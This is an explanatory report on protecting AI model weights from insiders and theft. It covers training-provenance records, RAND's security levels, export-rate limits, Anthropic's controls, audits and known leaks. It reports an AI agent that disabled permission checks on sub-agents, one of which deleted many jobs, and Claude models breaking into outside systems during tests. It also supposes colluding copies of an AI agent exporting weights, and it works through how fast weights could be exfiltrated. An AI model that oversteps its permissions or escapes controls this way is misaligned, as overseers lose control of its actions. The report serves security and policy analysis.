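A signed checkpoint shows who signed it, but not which data and code produced it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records this information during training. The platform hashes the training data, the starting model, the settings and the finished model, then signs the hashes together with a description of the software. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a file matches the record.

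In their tests on a single consumer GPU, creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, while training took between 13 and 231 seconds. The overhead was 3% for the shortest job and under 0.2% for the longest. The tests varied the number of passes through the data, which doesn't change the amount to hash. They therefore don't show what a large cluster would need. Hashing 14 TB would take two hours on one processor core at 2 GB per second, or about two minutes if 60 machines shared the work.

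The restrictions on users are a bigger drawback. Vandendriessche and colleagues don't let users run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. The platform offers only a few fixed TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, so nobody could use it to develop a large language model. The record's reliability also depends on the platform's operators being trustworthy. Someone who steals the signing key or breaks out of the isolated training environment can produce a false record.

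Other systems use hardware to check the platform itself. Atlas runs in memory protected by Intel's TDX and writes each step to a public log. Laminator also relies on protected hardware. AICert uses a security chip that records which software a machine started, but little of what happens afterwards. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with a stolen attestation key could forge records that rely on TDX.

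Even an accurate record doesn't show whether the training data were good. If someone slips 250 poisoned documents into the training set before the platform hashes it, the record will correctly list the poisoned set, and every later check will pass. Investigators who find a resulting backdoor could still prove which version of the data contained the documents and look for whoever had write access to it.

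## What do AI developers do about insiders today?

Developers describe their security only in general terms, so outsiders tend to estimate it on a scale published by RAND, an American research institute. For its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level adds minimum measures to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop | Where the weights are | Access and monitoring |
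|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | On internal systems, encrypted where practical | Access controls and a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Only on servers, always encrypted | Relevant staff, including the whole development team; a log of every use |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | At most 100 people with flexible access; staff check samples and software looks for anomalies |
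| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | On physically separate machines with hardware limits on output | No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval; nobody can edit the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | On a completely isolated network | Supervised access for everyone |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Such a company may have encryption, guarded data centres and hardware login keys but little protection against its own engineers.

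SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders. RAND would let nobody read the weights directly and offers three alternatives:

- Staff use a few fixed functions that the security team has approved, such as sending text and getting text back. The functions need careful design. One that returns a single chosen weight looks harmless, but a program could call it a trillion times.
- Up to 100 people run any code they like on a server that returns only a small amount of data.
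- Up to 50 people work freely with the weights in a room that has no network connection, and no electronic device may enter or leave.

At most 20 people can make copies of the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. RAND also wants employees trained to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, colleagues had noticed something beforehand.

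### Limits on outgoing data

The second alternative uses a firewall or a deliberately slow cable at the edge of the data centre to cap how much data can leave per second, and relies on the weights being large. At 100 megabits per second, the 2 TB of working weights for a trillion-parameter model would take about 44 hours to leave. A machine with Solar Open's 200-gigabit storage connection could send them in 80 seconds.

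A thief could shrink the weights before exporting them. RAND advises developers to assume that the thief will store each weight in 4 bits, which usually still gives a decent model. The table shows how long the export would take under several limits, including some that RAND suggests.

| Limit | 2 TB of 16-bit weights | 500 GB of 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
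| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 5% of the weights' size per year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1% of the weights' size per year (SL3) | 100 years | 25 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 570 years | 140 years |

RAND's suggestions for SL3 are somewhat inconsistent. It recommends keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 20 GB for this model. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month and allowing perhaps 50 such accounts, which adds up to 600 GB a year. One dishonest researcher could export only 12 GB a year, but 50 colluding accounts could export a compressed model in ten months. Collusion on that scale is unlikely among employees, but it might happen if copies of one AI agent held the accounts.

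A limit of 100 megabits per second is much looser. It gives the security team a weekend to notice an unusual transfer, which helps only if someone is monitoring transfers. In Linwei Ding's case, Google took 19 months to find the first uploads.

The limit also applies only to data sent over cables, so it doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a 2 TB drive. Preventing that requires either encrypting the drives and storing the keys elsewhere, or searching people at the door. The limit doesn't protect small files either, since someone could copy out a 1 GB collection of patient records in 80 seconds.

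Developers can't limit transfer speeds inside the cluster, because training and repairs need fast connections. An insider can therefore collect a whole checkpoint on one machine at full speed, and a limit on outgoing traffic slows him only when he tries to send it out of the building. If training spans two sites, the link between them also has to be inside the protected area.

### What Anthropic has promised and what it reports

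Twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published frameworks for managing severe AI risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, including some on security against model theft. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it.

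Even the top scorer, Anthropic, excludes some insiders from the threats its security standard covers. It protects its more capable Claude models under the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it narrowed in May 2025. According to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the standard previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore covers less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, though how much less depends on which employees count as sophisticated.

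The exclusion was still in place in August 2026, according to a security blogger's summary of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and that no leading developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

The report lists ten controls on access to the weights. Several match non-binding plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, when it said many of the planned measures were already in place.

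| Measure | In the 2024 plans | Among the ten controls of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person for access to weights | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware login keys | Yes | Yes |
| Only approved software can run | Yes | Yes |
| Central monitoring | Yes | Yes, with anomaly detection |
| Limits on outgoing data | No | Yes |
| Temporary access instead of permanent rights | Yes | Privileged cloud users must log in again every hour |
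| Research tools that don't expose the weights | Yes | No |
| Fake weights as bait for intruders | Yes | No |
| Programme for reporting insider risks | Yes | No |

The last three may well exist without being on the list. The remaining controls restrict which devices staff can use, where cloud storage can be, which parts of the network can communicate and where privileged commands can come from. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six, so readers can't tell, for instance, whether the second person's approval applies to every copy of the weights, or how low the limit on outgoing data is.

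Anthropic's current plans are goals, which are weaker than commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies on risk reports and a public roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of a goal to launch "moonshot" security research projects. Anthropic says it launched them by April 2026, but they can't make the weights safer until they produce results.

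### Agents that nobody was watching

Anthropic monitors its own AI agents separately. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor checks 25% of the significant actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to staff.

In one incident outside this system, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely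 have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

This is fairly good evidence that an agent with staff credentials can act as an insider without anyone intending harm. It also shows that a log helps little if it covers only the usual tools. Network controls also help little if they leave gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment.

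### Have outsiders checked?

Outsiders have checked parts of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the report's evidence and reasoning. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The attacks tested the monitoring system directly, but neither they nor the review tested the controls that protect the weights from theft.

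The industry has few independent checks. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important security projects, which suggests that good protocols don't exist yet. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells such audits.

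Without audits, statements about where companies stand on RAND's scale are estimates. Thiergart (May 2025) guessed in *Security* that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting work on SL4 and some much lower. She co-leads a task force on reaching SL5 and talks to these companies, but she stressed that the figures were informal. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent newsletter article, puts leading companies at roughly SL3. That rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement about sophisticated insiders, unless it covers only less capable insiders.

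### Training data, backups and repairs

RAND's report covers only model weights and explicitly leaves out training data. One reason it gives is that developers often collect data from public sources or buy it from sellers, so they don't have exclusive control over it. This is reasonable for web pages but not for medical records or a company's private archive. RAND's definition of weights also excludes the optimizer's moments, but that matters less because a thief can run the model without them.

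RAND's rules partly cover backups and repair traffic. From SL2 upwards, they apply to every copy of the weights, which should include the copies inside checkpoints and backups. SL2 also forbids sending plaintext weights over unencrypted channels. Taken literally, this rule bars a cluster from saving or repairing unencrypted checkpoints over an unencrypted network. It also bars GPUs that each hold part of the weights from exchanging them in plaintext over such a network during training. But the rule doesn't cover gradients and activations, which can reveal training text.

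SL3's approval rule for copies is harder to apply to training, because clusters save checkpoints far too often for an executive to approve each one. RAND accepts that training needs its own copy of the weights. The practical solution would be to treat the whole training cluster as one approved location, but the rule would then no longer restrict copying inside the cluster, including for repairs. The developer would have to protect those copies in other ways, such as by encrypting each checkpoint before it reaches the storage nodes.

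None of Anthropic's ten controls specifically covers training data, optimizer state, backups or repairs. Network segmentation and central monitoring could still protect all four, depending on how Anthropic has set them up. The 2024 plans mentioned separate permissions for other assets, including training techniques and settings.

### The public record of theft

The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025, but weights had leaked. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time became permanently public. It cites press reports about Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been giving Llama to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already given the weights to people outside the company, so tighter limits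 on their own networks would not have helped.

Later cases come close to theft but don't involve weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models. They had access to Mythos Preview, then under restricted release, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody reached the weights or customer data. In September, WDBO reported that Anthropic had described an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.

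The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice a theft, and one that does may not disclose it. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it closes other routes, for instance by vetting customers and making distillation harder.

### What the restrictions cost

RAND's experts agreed on the basic measures at SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about those that slow research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them very useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

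Both sides have a point, because how much an export limit hinders research depends on the work. Suppose a researcher with RAND's quota of 1 GB a month wants to study the activations of a model with a hidden dimension of 16,000. One layer's activations for a text of 8,000 tokens take up 256 MB, so she could export only about four such texts a month. If she runs her analysis on the protected server and exports only the results, she may hardly notice the limit, though she would probably have to rewrite her tools, because RAND admits that popular software for debugging and studying models doesn't meet its SL3 rules.

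The SL4 limit looks unworkable for a public service. Five percent of 2 TB is 100 GB a year, or about 20 billion tokens of text. A model writing 50 tokens per second to each user would reach that limit with a dozen users. A training cluster has no public users, so its limit could be much lower than the limit for machines that serve customers.

Thiergart wants developers to be able to reach SL5 but considers some traditional government methods too strict for them. She says that dividing information among staff as most secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that US security clearances take too long. Yet Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make this kind of division the central principle for protecting research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They acknowledge that their two highest levels could restrict remote work, travel and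 communication.

The disagreement is partly about what a company wants to protect. Protecting weights should hinder research less than protecting the methods behind them, because researchers can work with weights through an interface without holding a copy, but they have to know a method to work with it. An insider can also pass on a method in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data will catch.

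Other critics consider the existing protection too weak. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies that host them. It also argues that Anthropic's policy promises to withstand corporate spies at those companies, which Anthropic probably can't do. Anthropic gives the argument some support when it says that its computing now comes from providers whose security varies in maturity. Confidential computing may not solve the problem, because a cloud company controls both the building and the host software. Restricting Anthropic's own researchers, however strictly, wouldn't solve it either.
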